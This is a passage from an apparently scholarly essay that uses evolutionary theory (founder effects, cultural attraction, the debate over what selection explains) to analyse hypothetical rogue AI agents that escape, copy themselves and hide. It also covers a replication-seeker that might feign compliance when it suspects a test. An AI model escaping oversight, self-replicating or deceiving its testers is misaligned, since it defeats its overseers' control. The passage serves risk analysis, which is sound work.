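In a simpler model, Snyder and Ellner gave the most fertile individuals about three times as many expected offspring per year as the least fertile. They removed other sources of luck by fixing the number of young per year and the length of adult life. Traits still explained at most a quarter of the variance unless at least 80 per cent of the young survived to adulthood. In the example above, about 90 per cent of agents leave no copies, so luck should explain a large share of the variance there too. In the later *Time and Chance* (2021), Snyder,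 Ellner and Hooker also report that luck usually explains a large fraction of the differences in lifetime reproduction, and traits much less.

Successful individuals can also be a poor guide to which traits are good. Nearly all the kittiwakes with the most offspring were of above-average quality, but many high-quality birds had few or no offspring. About a fifth of the longest-lived plants had started life in more crowded places than the typical seedling. Snyder and Ellner advise researchers to observe individuals directly and repeatedly rather than reason backwards from lifetime success. Treating an agent's large number of copies as evidence about its goals is the same kind of backward reasoning.

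Yet natural selection plainly shaped kittiwakes, as their wings show. Snyder and Ellner explain that luck matters less to a population than to its members, because luck's effect on the average trait shrinks in proportion to population size. Luck can therefore account for much of the variation in reproductive success within a paradigm Darwinian population, if the population is large and the same traits keep their advantage for many generations. Kittiwakes have met both conditions, but a rogue AI population might meet neither.

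### Populations that start from a few agents

A rogue population might well begin with one agent or a handful. It would then start with whatever traits those founders happened to have, even if the traits were rare in the population they came from. Biologists call this a founder effect. It differs from Godfrey-Smith's bottleneck (B), which is about how an individual starts rather than a population.

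Luck has an especially large effect at this stage. Suppose a population starts with one agent of variant A and one of variant B, with the original success rates of 11 and 10 per cent. If there is no limit on hosts, A's lineage has about a 9.5 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and B's has about 8.2 per cent. When only one lineage survives, it is B's about 46 per cent of the time. If the population started with 100 agents of each variant, both lineages would almost certainly survive, and A's small advantage would have time to affect the outcome.

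If every agent in a rogue population descends from one founder, they may all have the same goal simply because they inherited it, without any selection between goals. This applies whether the founder's goal was to replicate or to keep a website online.

However, some agents may be more likely than others to escape and become founders. Suppose one in 1,000 of a company's agents has a replication-seeking goal. If three agents escape at random, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that none of them has it. But if agents with that goal are 100 times as likely to escape as the others, they make up about 9 per cent of those that escape, and the chance that at least one of the three has it is about one in four. The goal would then be far more common among the founders than among the company's agents, even before any founder had copied itself. Knowing which agents tend to escape may therefore be more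 useful for predicting the goals of a young rogue population than knowing which ones copy themselves fastest.

Comparing several populations would help distinguish a founder effect from selection. In the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, pink shells are most common in some populations, and yellow or brown shells in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* describes a debate about these snails that began in the 1950s and continues today. If ten rogue populations started separately and each kept a different founder's goal, founder effects would be a good explanation. If they started with different goals and all came to have the same one, the explanation would have to be something that affected all ten, such as selection.

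## Biased copying as a rival explanation of common goals

If ten rogue populations started with different goals and all ended with the same one, the cause could be selection, but it could also be biased copying. The agents' goals might change in the same direction each time they make a copy. A goal could then become common even if the agents that had it left no more copies than the rest. In the Price equation, this change falls under the inheritance term. Anthropologists who study the same process in human culture call it cultural attraction.

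### Why Cinderella survives

The anthropologist Dan Sperber developed the theory in *Explaining Culture* (1996). People who retell Cinderella almost never repeat it word for word, yet the story survives. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, explain that Sperber attributes its survival to changes that aren't random. The pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother may be especially memorable, so they keep reappearing in retellings. An attractor is a version that retellings tend to move towards. Identifying an attractor does not explain why people drift towards it, and Sperber wanted researchers to look for the causes, such as how memory works.

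Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. If students copied exactly, the error would pass from notebook to notebook, but each student writes the correct spelling without thinking about it. The spelling is stable because the students all make the same correction, even though none copied faithfully.

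Claidière and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with the word "data". Suppose English speakers borrow it from Latin and say either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English sounds better, but each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Starting from one "day-ta" in 1,000, the mixture settles at 86 per cent "day-ta" after 40 steps. "Day-ta" becomes common because people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", even though each "day-ta" leads to only 5.1 further uses in total, compared with nine for each "dar-ta".

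Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction, in which a type becomes common mainly by producing more of itself. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that "attraction" then covers almost any directional change. They prefer to limit the term to changes that happen during transmission and to contrast it with selection. This narrow sense is more useful for analyzing rogue agents, because a selection argument depends on whether selection or changes during transmission made a goal common.

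### How agents could drift together

Such drift does not occur when agents copy their files exactly, but it can when they summarise their notes, rewrite their instructions or train successors. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that people pass on ideas largely through processes like argument and selective trust, whose usual function may not be to reproduce ideas faithfully. Similarly, an agent reads its predecessor's notes to do a job, and has no particular reason to preserve what they say.

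Suppose each website agent writes a new summary of its notes for the next copy. If the model's training makes it focus on the task, "keep spare copies running" may gradually become "keep the website running". But if summaries tend to drop conditions, as the short handover file did, every lineage would drift towards permanent copying. Either change could happen repeatedly because the same weights produce every summary. Attraction can therefore be strong even when all the weights in a population are identical and selection has no variation in them to act on.

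Models from different companies may also lean the same way. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six companies a 42-question survey on topics such as human nature, knowledge and morality. The models agreed on about half of the 119 positions it covered. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the models are not independent, because they share training data and methods. The later stages of training may contribute to the resemblance. On a separate questionnaire, a version of Llama 3.1 70B without those stages rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do. The fully trained version gave significantly lower ratings, close to those of the other eight models.

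Training successors could add another bias, because child models trained the way Hintze trained his would probably lose much the same knowledge.

### A model with two goals

A small model shows how attraction and selection combine. Suppose every agent has either a replication-seeking goal or an ordinary one, such as keeping a website online. When a replication-seeker makes a copy, the copy has the ordinary goal with probability 0.2. When an ordinary agent makes a copy, the copy is a replication-seeker with probability 0.01. All agents leave the same number of copies. If *r* is the share of replication-seekers in one generation, their share in the next is

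0.8*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*).

The share of replication-seekers, *r*, stops changing when the losses, 0.2*r*, equal the gains, 0.01(1 − *r*), which happens at *r* = 0.01/0.21, or 4.8 per cent. This figure does not depend on the starting share. Even if the founder was a replication-seeker, ordinary agents are in the majority by the fourth generation.

Now suppose replication-seekers leave 1.1 times as many copies as ordinary agents. Their share in the next generation becomes

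(1.1 × 0.8*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)) / (1 + 0.1*r*),

where the bottom line is the average number of copies relative to an ordinary agent's. The share now settles at 7.3 per cent. At that point, selection adds about 0.7 percentage points per generation and biased copying takes them away again. To make up half the population, replication-seekers would have to leave 1.63 times as many copies as the others.

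The table gives the long-run share of replication-seekers for different switching probabilities and copying rates.

| Chance that a replication-seeker's copy is ordinary | Chance that an ordinary agent's copy is replication-seeking | Replication-seekers leave 0.9 times as many copies | Equal numbers of copies | Replication-seekers leave 1.1 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
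| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 92% | 95% | 96% |

In the middle row, copying is equally likely to change either goal, so there is no attraction towards either. Selection then has a large effect, and a modest change in copying rates moves the share from 9 to 90 per cent. In the other two rows, the same change moves the share by only about four percentage points.

The worrying case is the bottom row, where replication-seekers make up 92 per cent of the population even though they leave fewer copies than ordinary agents. Evidence that selection is weak, or even that it works against replication-seeking goals, would therefore not show that such goals will stay rare.

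Switching also means that no agent needs to start with the goal, unlike in Lo and Zhao's model. With both probabilities at 0.01 and the 1.1 advantage, a population that starts with no replication-seekers would have a majority of them after about 26 generations.

### Whether selection can decide between attractors

Sperber thought that attraction would usually swamp selection in human culture. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, replied that very strong attractors can instead let selection determine the outcome.

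Their example is beliefs about the moon, scored from 0 to 1. Someone at 0 thinks the moon is a being with moods and intentions, and someone at 1 thinks it is a big rock. Mixed beliefs are possible but hard to keep straight, so people who learn one simplify it. In the simulation, a learner who picks up a belief below 0.6 moves halfway towards 0, and a learner who picks up one above 0.6 moves halfway towards 1. Selection comes from how learners choose whom to learn from. They choose a person with belief *x* with probability proportional to 1 + 0.05*x*, so a person at 1 is 5 per cent more likely to be chosen than a person at 0.

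Henrich and Boyd started with 200 people whose beliefs were spread evenly over the range. The mixed beliefs soon disappeared. After that, the attractors made no difference because nobody moved between them, and the 5 per cent advantage determined which belief spread. If 40 per cent of people start on the rock side, that view should reach 99 per cent in about 100 rounds, ignoring chance. They found that chance could still carry the population to the other attractor when the population was small or the advantage slight.

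The same could happen with agents' notes. Summarizing might turn every muddled set of notes into either "keep running" or "finish the job and stop". If agents never misread notes that clear, even a small difference in how often the two versions were copied would eventually determine which one took over.

Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, answered that attraction is probabilistic. People are more likely to move towards an attractor than away from it, but some do move away, and then both attraction and selection affect the result. Claidière and Sperber also objected, as Acerbi and Mesoudi describe, that selection might favour a mixed belief that is not an attractor. Learners would keep simplifying it, and the population would end up at whichever attractor the belief tends to turn into.

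The two-goal model shows how much that first objection matters. If copies never switch goals, a 1.1-fold advantage eventually makes every agent a replication-seeker, as Henrich and Boyd would predict. If copies switch with a probability of 0.01 in each direction, replication-seekers eventually make up 90 per cent of the population. If the probability of switching away from replication-seeking rises to 0.2, they make up 7.3 per cent. Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's position intuitively more convincing, but think only evidence can settle how much each process contributes. For AI agents, that means measuring how often copies switch goals, and in which direction.

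### Chains of language models

Psychologists study attraction with a version of the telephone game, in which each person learns something from the previous person and passes it on. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish published a mathematical theory of such chains in 2007. In their theory, each learner begins with a prior, which is how probable it considers each possible language before hearing any sentences. It hears some sentences, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language according to the updated probabilities and produces sentences for the next learner. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes this as a Gibbs sampler, a standard method of sampling from a probability distribution. In the long run, each language appears as often as its probability under the learners' prior, whatever language the first learner spoke.

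The two-goal model can be read in the same way. Suppose agents infer their predecessor's goal from its notes and adopt it. If they expect one agent in 21 to be a replication-seeker, and the notes point to the right goal 98.8 per cent of the time, the probability of switching is about 0.2 away from replication and 0.01 towards it. Fairly reliable notes are therefore not enough to preserve a goal that the agents reading them consider unlikely. Chazelle and Wang show that what learners are taught can last if each training session is slightly longer than the one before. For agents, this would mean passing on ever longer records.

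Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains with six language models. The first agent in a chain received a text written by a person and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each later agent did the same with the previous agent's text, for 50 steps in all. Perez and colleagues ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts, giving 100 chains for every model and task. Each text had exactly one successor, so selection between texts was impossible.

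They measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), then fitted a straight line predicting the final score from the initial one. The attractor is the score that the line leaves unchanged. For the line "final = 0.1 + 0.5 × initial", it is 0.2. The attractor's strength is one minus the slope, which is 0.5 in this example. Every combination of model, task and measure had an attractor, but this criterion is easy to meet, since any slope between −1 and 1 counts.

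Toxicity fell quickly to near zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. An agent told to write whatever its successor needs might therefore drift faster than one told to restate its notes. The direction of change sometimes depended on the model, since texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. Results after one step also did not always predict later results. On one task, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama3-8B after the first step, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic after nine.

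Ren and colleagues also ran chains in 2024, in which models learned from examples in their prompts. According to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), subtle biases in the models grew stronger along the chain. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tests chains in which learning changes the weights and each generation gives the next 50,000 passages of text. It treats the model's built-in biases as equivalent to Griffiths and Kalish's prior, and suggests that passing on this much text slows the growth of those biases but does not stop it. When less text is passed on, the next model has to fill in more for itself. The short handover file that can give selection more variation to act on would therefore also leave more room for attraction.

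Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found less drift than this might suggest. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing.) They gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and had it generate training examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those examples and repeated the process. Another model scored the trait's strength out of 100. In one set of experiments, where the examples were free-form documents, the trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs.

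The amount of text strongly affected whether traits persisted. When each generation produced 250 or 1,000 examples, a mystical, effusive tone stayed roughly constant. With a few dozen examples, traits often faded, and the rare increases were fragile. Superstitious optimism created with 24 examples grew until the model produced little except lucky emojis, but when created with 26 examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle.

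Roe and colleagues found that traits grew much more reliably when they kept training the same model, each time rewarding it for answers like its own latest ones over answers from the original model. Restarting from the original each time mostly prevented this growth. A rogue agent that kept fine-tuning its own weights on its preferred answers could therefore exaggerate whatever disposition it started with. This would be attraction towards an extreme, but the training method would set the direction, and a lineage that started with a different disposition might move towards a different extreme.

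None of these chains included a replication-seeking goal. The closest evidence about goals is the takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues, but it left the original instructions in place, so it doesn't show what a model would do with only its predecessor's summary.

### When Claude talks to Claude

In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two instances of its model Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, the conversation tended to end in a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) notes that the instruction behind these conversations was minimal and open-ended. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) states that more than 90 per cent of the conversations went through the same phases. The two instances discussed philosophy, then thanked each other profusely, and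 finally exchanged little more than symbols. One suggestion is that each instance returned a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm, so that a small bias built up over many turns.

Nearly all the conversations reached the same spiritual state because the same model was on both sides. No conversation produced any others, so the spiritual ones did not crowd out the rest, though an outsider who saw only the final messages might suppose they had.

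Ko and Geiping tested whether models also have attractors in a more structured setting. Two agents debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and a program mapped the replies by similarity. When both agents ran on the same model, the debates started in a shared region and ended in one typical of that model. Giving the agents neutral roles instead of opposing sides made little difference. When the agents ran on different models, each usually moved towards the other's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In a rogue population that mixed several models, the most influential model might therefore shape the notes that all the agents passed on, even if its own agents left no more copies than the rest.

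Lopez-Sola and colleagues had models talk to themselves for 60 messages and found that models from several companies reached the bliss state. The models gave a larger share of safe answers on safety tests after these conversations, and the increase was largest after conversations that had reached the bliss state. This attractor, at least, didn't lead towards harmful behaviour. It also isn't clear that the attractor would survive copying, since a new agent would inherit it only if given the conversation or notes from it.

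### Telling attraction from selection

How common a goal is at one moment is weak evidence of which process made it common. In the two-goal model, replication-seekers make up 90 per cent of the population if they copy 1.1 times as fast as ordinary agents and 1 per cent of each type's copies switch to the other goal. The share is the same if all agents copy equally fast but 1 per cent of replication-seekers' copies become ordinary and 9 per cent of ordinary agents' copies become replication-seekers.

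An investigator could distinguish these cases with records of who copied whom, which would show how many copies each kind of agent left and how often a copy's goal differed from its parent's. Without such records, the speed of the change could still be a clue. If replication-seekers have a 1.1 advantage and copying is exact, their share rises by only 0.1 percentage points per generation when they are 1 per cent of the population, but by 2.4 points when they are half. Attraction is fastest at the beginning. In the bottom row of the table, where both kinds leave equal numbers of copies, the share would rise by about 20 points in a generation from 1 per cent, and by 9.5 points from 50 per cent. Acerbi and Mesoudi also point out that attraction, unlike selection, does not need variation. If every agent started with the same ordinary goal and most of their copies soon had a different one, selection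 could not have started the change.

Researchers could also switch off each process in turn. If every agent in a sealed test environment left exactly one copy, any steady movement towards a goal would be due to attraction. If agents could leave different numbers of copies but had to pass on their notes and instructions word for word, any such movement would be due to selection or chance.

Eriksson and Coultas ran similar experiments with people, using stories that contained disgusting details. In one, people retold the stories from memory, and the disgusting parts survived better than the rest. In another, people chose which stories to read and pass on but could not change them, and the disgusting material again did better. Acerbi and Mesoudi think selection had the larger effect, and they say they know of no other experiment that explicitly compared the two processes. The less disgusting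 material had vanished by the end of the chains with choice, whereas some of it survived the retelling.

If separate populations all run the same model, either selection or attraction could lead them to the same goal. Changing the model while keeping the same notes and hosts would help distinguish the two. If the population then settled on a different goal, even though agents with each goal left as many copies as before, the cause would be the way the model rewrites notes. Changing only the hosts would test for selection, because different hosts may favour different agents.

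Even with complete records, researchers must choose what to count. Acerbi and Mesoudi imagine someone who has three ideas and passes on two of them unchanged. If the ideas are the units, two were copied and one was not, which is selection. If people are the units, the learner has a different set of ideas from the teacher, which looks like attraction. Similarly, if an agent passes on its notes on staying online but leaves out those on shutting down, this is selection if we count notes and attraction if we count agents.

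## Whether selection explains one agent's goals or only how common they are

Suppose complete records show that replication-seeking agents outnumber the rest of a rogue population because they left more copies. Selection then explains why these agents are common, but it may not explain why a particular one has the goal of copying itself. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1980s over whether selection can explain a trait of any one individual.

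### The classroom

Sober gave the best-known example in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). A school admits children to a room only if they read well. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads well, but it doesn't explain why any one child does. Each child read well before applying and would still read well if the school had turned them away. To explain why one child reads well, we would have to look at that child's lessons.

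Sober drew the same conclusion about natural selection. It can explain why a population of giraffes consists of long-necked individuals rather than other, short-necked ones, but not why a given giraffe has a long neck rather than a short one, which depends on inheritance and development. Philosophers call this the Negative View. The Positive View is that selection sometimes does explain an individual's traits.

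The children in the classroom existed before the school chose among them, whereas natural selection affects which individuals are born. The philosopher Karen Neander replied to Sober in a series of papers from 1988 to 1995, and her argument depends on selection being cumulative. A complex trait such as a grasping hand needs many changes, each building on earlier ones. When selection multiplies the animals that have the early changes, later mutations occur in those animals, and variants that were once very improbable become likely. On this view selection helps to create the hand, so it is part of the reason that any particular person has an opposable thumb.

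Sober answered in 1995 with a small family tree, which Birch reconstructs in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (2012). The organisms reproduce asexually. A mother of type G has two daughters, while her neighbour of type B has none, because selection favours G. If selection had favoured B instead, either the mother would have left no offspring, so the daughters would never have existed, or she would have had the same daughters and they would still have been G. Since neither daughter would have been B in either case, Sober infers that selection does not explain why a daughter is G rather than B.

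Even if selection explains why the daughter exists, it does not follow that selection explains what she is like. Sober gives the example of his own sweet tooth, which explains why he orders dessert, and so why a waiter brings him one, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. Birch rejects the Negative View but agrees on this point. If whatever explained a person's existence also explained their traits, one could explain a person's opposable thumb by pointing out that an appendix had helped that person's ancestors to survive.

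### Whether an individual could have had other parents

Sober's argument leaves open the possibility that, if selection had favoured B, the same daughter would have been born to the neighbour and inherited B from her. Pust (2001), in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, identified origin essentialism as the claim that rules this out. Origin essentialism, associated with Saul Kripke, is the view that an individual could not have had different parents. On this view, if a woman's parents had never met, another couple might have had a daughter and given her the same name, but that daughter would have been a different person.

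Most support for the claim comes from intuitions about cases like this one. *Individual essentialism in biology* (Devitt 2018) argues for it from biology instead, and concludes that an organism's history is part of what makes it that organism.

Pust thinks the Positive View's defenders can't succeed if origin essentialism is true, but that rejecting it would not prove them right. They would need another rule for deciding who is the same individual, and simple rules fail. Suppose, for example, that sharing one parent with the original were enough. If a child's mother and father had each had a child with someone else instead, both of those children would have been the original child, which is impossible.

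The philosopher Patrick Forber argued in 2005 that an account of what selection explains should not depend on metaphysics of this kind. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, replies that both sides depend on it. He imagines claiming that he got to work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he woke up that morning. To show what would have happened otherwise, he describes a morning on which he dies in his sleep, then points to his colleague Charlotte arriving at 9:30 and says, "that's me". Nobody would accept this, and someone who says that different selection would have given this giraffe a short neck must likewise explain why the short-necked animal would be the same giraffe.

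In everyday cases, continuity links the actual individual to the imagined one. A runner who says she could have finished the race if she had trained harder is talking about someone who already existed when the training began. When selection differs over several generations, there is no such link, because none of the animals at the end were alive when the two histories diverged. Helgeson is right that the Positive View needs something to replace continuity. He also suggests that some of its defenders may be asking a different question, which is why the giraffe has a long neck, without comparing it to the same giraffe with a short one. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, likewise attributes much of the dispute to the two sides explaining different things.

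Birch grants that an individual could not have had other parents, but criticises Sober's test for explanation, which says that a cause explains an outcome only if changing the cause would have produced the alternative. Suppose a traveller is stuck in London because leaves are blocking the line to Paris and the train drivers are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would have got her to Paris on its own, so the test implies that neither the leaves nor the strike explains why she is stuck, which is absurd.

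Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to imagine the most plausible way the alternative could have happened and check what would have had to be different. For a particular bat to have feathers rather than fur, its ancestors would have needed different mutations and also different selection, because otherwise the badly adapted animals with something between fur and feathers would have died out. Selection therefore helps to explain why the bat has fur.

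Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, objects that the question of why this bat has fur rather than feathers assumes that the bat exists. Selection can affect whether it exists, but given that it does, only inheritance, mutation and development affect what covers it. This is a strong reply to Birch's story, in which the only change needed in selection is one that lets the altered line survive long enough to produce the bat. But the reply depends on stipulating what the question assumes, so more facts about bats could not settle the dispute.

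### How a goal spreads and how it arises

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of explanation that selection might give. A distribution explanation assumes that certain variants exist and accounts for how common each one is. An origin explanation accounts for how a variant came to exist at all. Selection clearly gives distribution explanations. It may also help explain origins, even though it can act on a variant only after the variant has appeared. Dennett's review highlights a passage in which Godfrey-Smith says that selection can reshape a population so that the ordinary sources of variation become more likely to produce a given variant.

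Selection does this by making intermediate forms numerous. Suppose a new goal requires two changes to an agent's notes, and the second does nothing without the first. Each change occurs by accident in one copy in 10,000. If only one agent in each generation has the first change, and it makes one copy, the complete goal will take 10,000 generations to appear on average. Now suppose the first change helps agents to copy themselves, and selection has spread it to 5,000 agents that make one copy each. The chance that at least one of those copies has the second change is

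1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39 per cent

per generation, so the average wait is about two and a half generations. The second change is as much an accident as before, but it now has 5,000 chances per generation to complete the goal. This works only if the first change is useful by itself, which is why cumulative selection needs continuity.

Origin explanations still leave Sober's question open. They explain why some agent or other came to have the goal, and distribution explanations explain why many agents have it, but neither explains why a particular agent has it. According to Birch, the Negative View allows that selection explains both the origin and the distribution of traits in a population. So Neander can be right that cumulative selection is creative even if Sober is right about individuals. Forber also noticed that the two views are compatible.

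### A trained copy and an evolved agent

Two hypothetical rogue agents both want to spread. The first, the trained copy, uses a model that accidentally acquired a replication-seeking goal during a company's training. One agent using that model escaped, and exact copying has since produced a million agents, including this one.

The other can be called the evolved agent. Its early ancestors had only a slight tendency to keep running. Over thousands of generations, small inherited changes to their notes turned that tendency into a set of habits for spreading and staying hidden. Agents with each new habit left more copies than agents without it.

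| Question | Trained copy | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the goal common? | Selection, if agents with other goals left fewer copies | Selection |
| How did the goal arise? | The company's training | Small changes, most of them in forms that selection had already made numerous |
| Why does this agent have it? | Its parent had it, and the first agent got it from training | Its parent had it; whether selection is also part of the answer is disputed |

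For the trained copy, selection might not explain even how common the goal is, because a founder effect alone could have made it universal.

Training is also more like teaching than like the school's admission rule. A school can fill a room with good readers by admitting only good readers or by teaching the children already there. Training changes the model itself, so it explains why that model has its goal. If the company had trained ten models and released only the one with the best test results, the release decision would have been an admission rule. It would explain why the released model is one that did well on the tests, but not how that model became good at them.

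Birch's method gives selection only a small role in the trained copy's case. In the most plausible story where this agent wants to keep a website online, the company trained the model differently. The story would also need different selection only if agents with the website goal could not have kept a lineage going, and an ordinary copying disadvantage, such as 10 per cent, might not have stopped them.

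The same method gives selection a larger role in explaining the evolved agent's goal. For the agent to have some other elaborate goal, its ancestors would have needed a long series of different changes, and those changes would have had to survive. Witteveen could reply that, given that the agent exists, its goal came from its parent's notes and any changes made in copying them.

Birch's reason for wanting a better answer also applies to the evolved agent. A biologist could know everything about how a chameleon develops its sticky tongue and gripping claws, and still be amazed when it hatches, climbs a tree and catches an insect. Knowing how the parts grow doesn't explain why they suit the chameleon's surroundings so well. Similarly, an investigator could trace all of the evolved agent's habits to its parent's notes and still wonder why they work together so well to keep it hidden. A history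 of selection removes the mystery, whether one counts it as explaining this agent's habits or only the existence of agents like it.

Origin essentialism is harder to apply to software than to animals. An animal develops from one particular fertilised egg, but a new agent could start from either of two identical files on different disks. Even if it would have been the same agent either way, that wouldn't help the Positive View, because it would also have had the same goal. Selection could have made a difference to the agent's goal only if the same agent might have started from files containing another goal, and it is hard to see what would make it the same agent.

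People who ask about a rogue agent may not care about this distinction. Someone who asks why the agent on her server wants to spread may be asking about whichever agent is there, rather than that particular one. Selection can explain that, because if it had favoured agents with other goals, one of those would probably have reached her server instead. Pust notices a similar ambiguity in Sober's family tree, where "generation III" refers to different organisms in different possible histories. Likewise, the admission rule explains why the child in the front seat reads well if the question is about whoever sits there.

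Selection can sometimes also affect an individual that already exists. Cheng argues that the Negative View is false as a universal claim, and gives horizontal gene transfer as one of three kinds of counterexample. Agents could acquire goals in a similar way by reading notes. Suppose an agent starts with only an instruction to keep a website online, later reads a shared archive, and adopts the goal of spreading from a note that has become common there through selection. If selection had favoured another note, the same agent might have read that one and kept its original goal. The agent existed before it read the note, so this argument doesn't depend on a theory about who its parents could have been.

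Witteveen discusses a related example from the philosopher Tim Lewens, in which an animal develops a trait normally only if enough of its neighbours have a certain trait, and selection keeps the neighbours' trait common. Witteveen classes this as a developmental explanation that happens to include selection. One could class the archive case the same way, but selection among the notes would still be part of why this agent changed its goal.

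### Predicting a goal without explaining it

Someone who meets a child from Sober's classroom can expect the child to read well, although the admission rule doesn't explain why that child reads well. Similarly, if 90 per cent of the agents in a rogue population seek replication, there is a 90 per cent chance that an agent picked at random does, whether the goal became common through selection, a founder's training or biased copying. The Negative View is therefore no reason to expect a rogue agent to be harmless.

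But people rarely meet agents at random. Suppose only 10 per cent of agents seek replication, but each of them tries to get onto nine times as many computers as an ordinary agent. Half of the agents that turn up on people's computers will then be replication-seekers. Other information about an agent can also change the odds that it seeks replication. If its weights come from a model whose agents seldom seek replication, the frequency among those agents is a better guide than the frequency in the whole population.

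Nobody has counted how many agents have each goal. An investigator with such a count could use it without knowing what caused the frequencies. A selection argument is an attempt to estimate these frequencies from theory, so predictions based on it can be no better than its assumptions about variation, heredity and copying success.

The cause also matters when someone uses how common a goal is in one population to estimate how common it is in another. If a million agents seek to replicate because of one company's training mistake, a population descended from a different company's model may contain no such agents. If selection had produced the goal independently in several populations with different founders, it would be more reasonable to expect the goal in a new population running on similar hosts.

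### Treating evolving things as agents

Biologists often say that genes compete, pursue strategies or act in their own interests. Godfrey-Smith thinks such talk mixes metaphor with literal claims and has a "peculiar psychological power". He borrows the term "Darwinian paranoia" from the writer Richard Francis for the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He groups selfish genes and memes (ideas that spread as people copy them) with demonic possession and Freud's id and superego, as stories about hidden beings with agendas.

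His alternative is to describe a population, suppose that a certain mutation appears in it, and ask what would happen to that mutation, without having to decide who benefits.

Dennett, who defends talk of genes as agents, says he looked in Godfrey-Smith's book for cases where such talk had misled biologists and found none. He also points out that Godfrey-Smith uses this language himself, for example when he writes that a larger organism suppresses the evolution of its cells. Dennett thinks there is no sharp line between real agents and things that are merely useful to think of as agents, and that biologists lose a good tool if they insist on one.

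Rogue AI offers a plausible case of the kind Dennett asked for. Few people who hear that a gene "wants" to spread think that it makes plans. An AI agent can make plans, so people who hear that a lineage behaves as if it wanted to spread may easily conclude that each agent in it wants to spread. Suppose the descendants of the website agent are running on thousands of computers. A biologist might describe the lineage's strategy as hiding and multiplying, even though every agent in it is only trying to keep a website online.

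One way to test whether an agent has the goal it reports is to satisfy that goal and see whether the agent keeps copying itself. If someone moves the website to a secure server, an agent that made copies to protect the website should stop making them, while a replication-seeker should continue. The test can fail, because a replication-seeker that suspected a trap might stop for a while. But the two descriptions predict different behaviour, so the difference matters even if Dennett is right that agency has no sharp boundary. No similar test can be applied to the lineage, because the lineage doesn't make decisions.

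Talk of a rogue agent's goals can be literal, even if we accept Godfrey-Smith's warning. An agent may write down what it is trying to achieve, make a plan, and choose another plan when the first one fails. This behaviour is evidence of a goal, regardless of how many copies the agent's ancestors left. Within one population, an agent may come to want backups after reading a note that recommends them, even though the note itself spreads without having a goal.

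Godfrey-Smith's preferred question can still be asked about agents with real goals. One treats the goal as a trait like any other and asks how many copies an agent with that goal would leave if it appeared in the population. An agent that wants to spread may leave fewer copies than one that wants to keep a website online, for instance if its constant copying gets it caught.

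## How a rogue population could become more or less Darwinian over time

The number of copies an agent with a given goal would leave depends on the population it appears in, and that population can change. A rogue population might start as identical copies of one agent, become a mix of agents with different inherited notes, and later form teams with one coordinator each. Each change would move it to a different place in Godfrey-Smith's space of dimensions. In the exchange published by Dennett and colleagues, Sterelny says that wolf packs could likewise be a marginal Darwinian population at one time and a paradigm one at another.

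### How an animal's cells lost their independence

Godfrey-Smith calls a population's movement away from the paradigm corner "de-Darwinization". His main example is the origin of animals. Their single-celled ancestors competed with one another, and a cell that did well could have descendants indefinitely, which most cells in an animal's body cannot.

Human body cells vary a great deal. Godfrey-Smith cites an estimate that every possible change to a single letter of human DNA occurs hundreds of times a day somewhere in one person's body. But almost none of these changes reach later generations, because each person develops from a single cell and the germ line is separate from the rest of the body. In Dennett's summary, body cells score low on reproductive competition (α) and on dependence on intrinsic character (S), because their location determines whether they can found the next generation.

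Animals became more Darwinian as their cells became less so. The same could happen to agents. Suppose the website agent's descendants form teams, and only each team's coordinator can start new teams. Selection among individual helpers would nearly stop, but the teams would form a new population that varies and reproduces. Low scores for individual agents are therefore reassuring only if larger units, such as teams, are not reproducing instead.

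Godfrey-Smith stresses that when biological populations become more or less Darwinian, the change has no purpose. Among agents it might have one, since a coordinator could withhold credentials from its helpers to stop them copying themselves.

### Four stages compared

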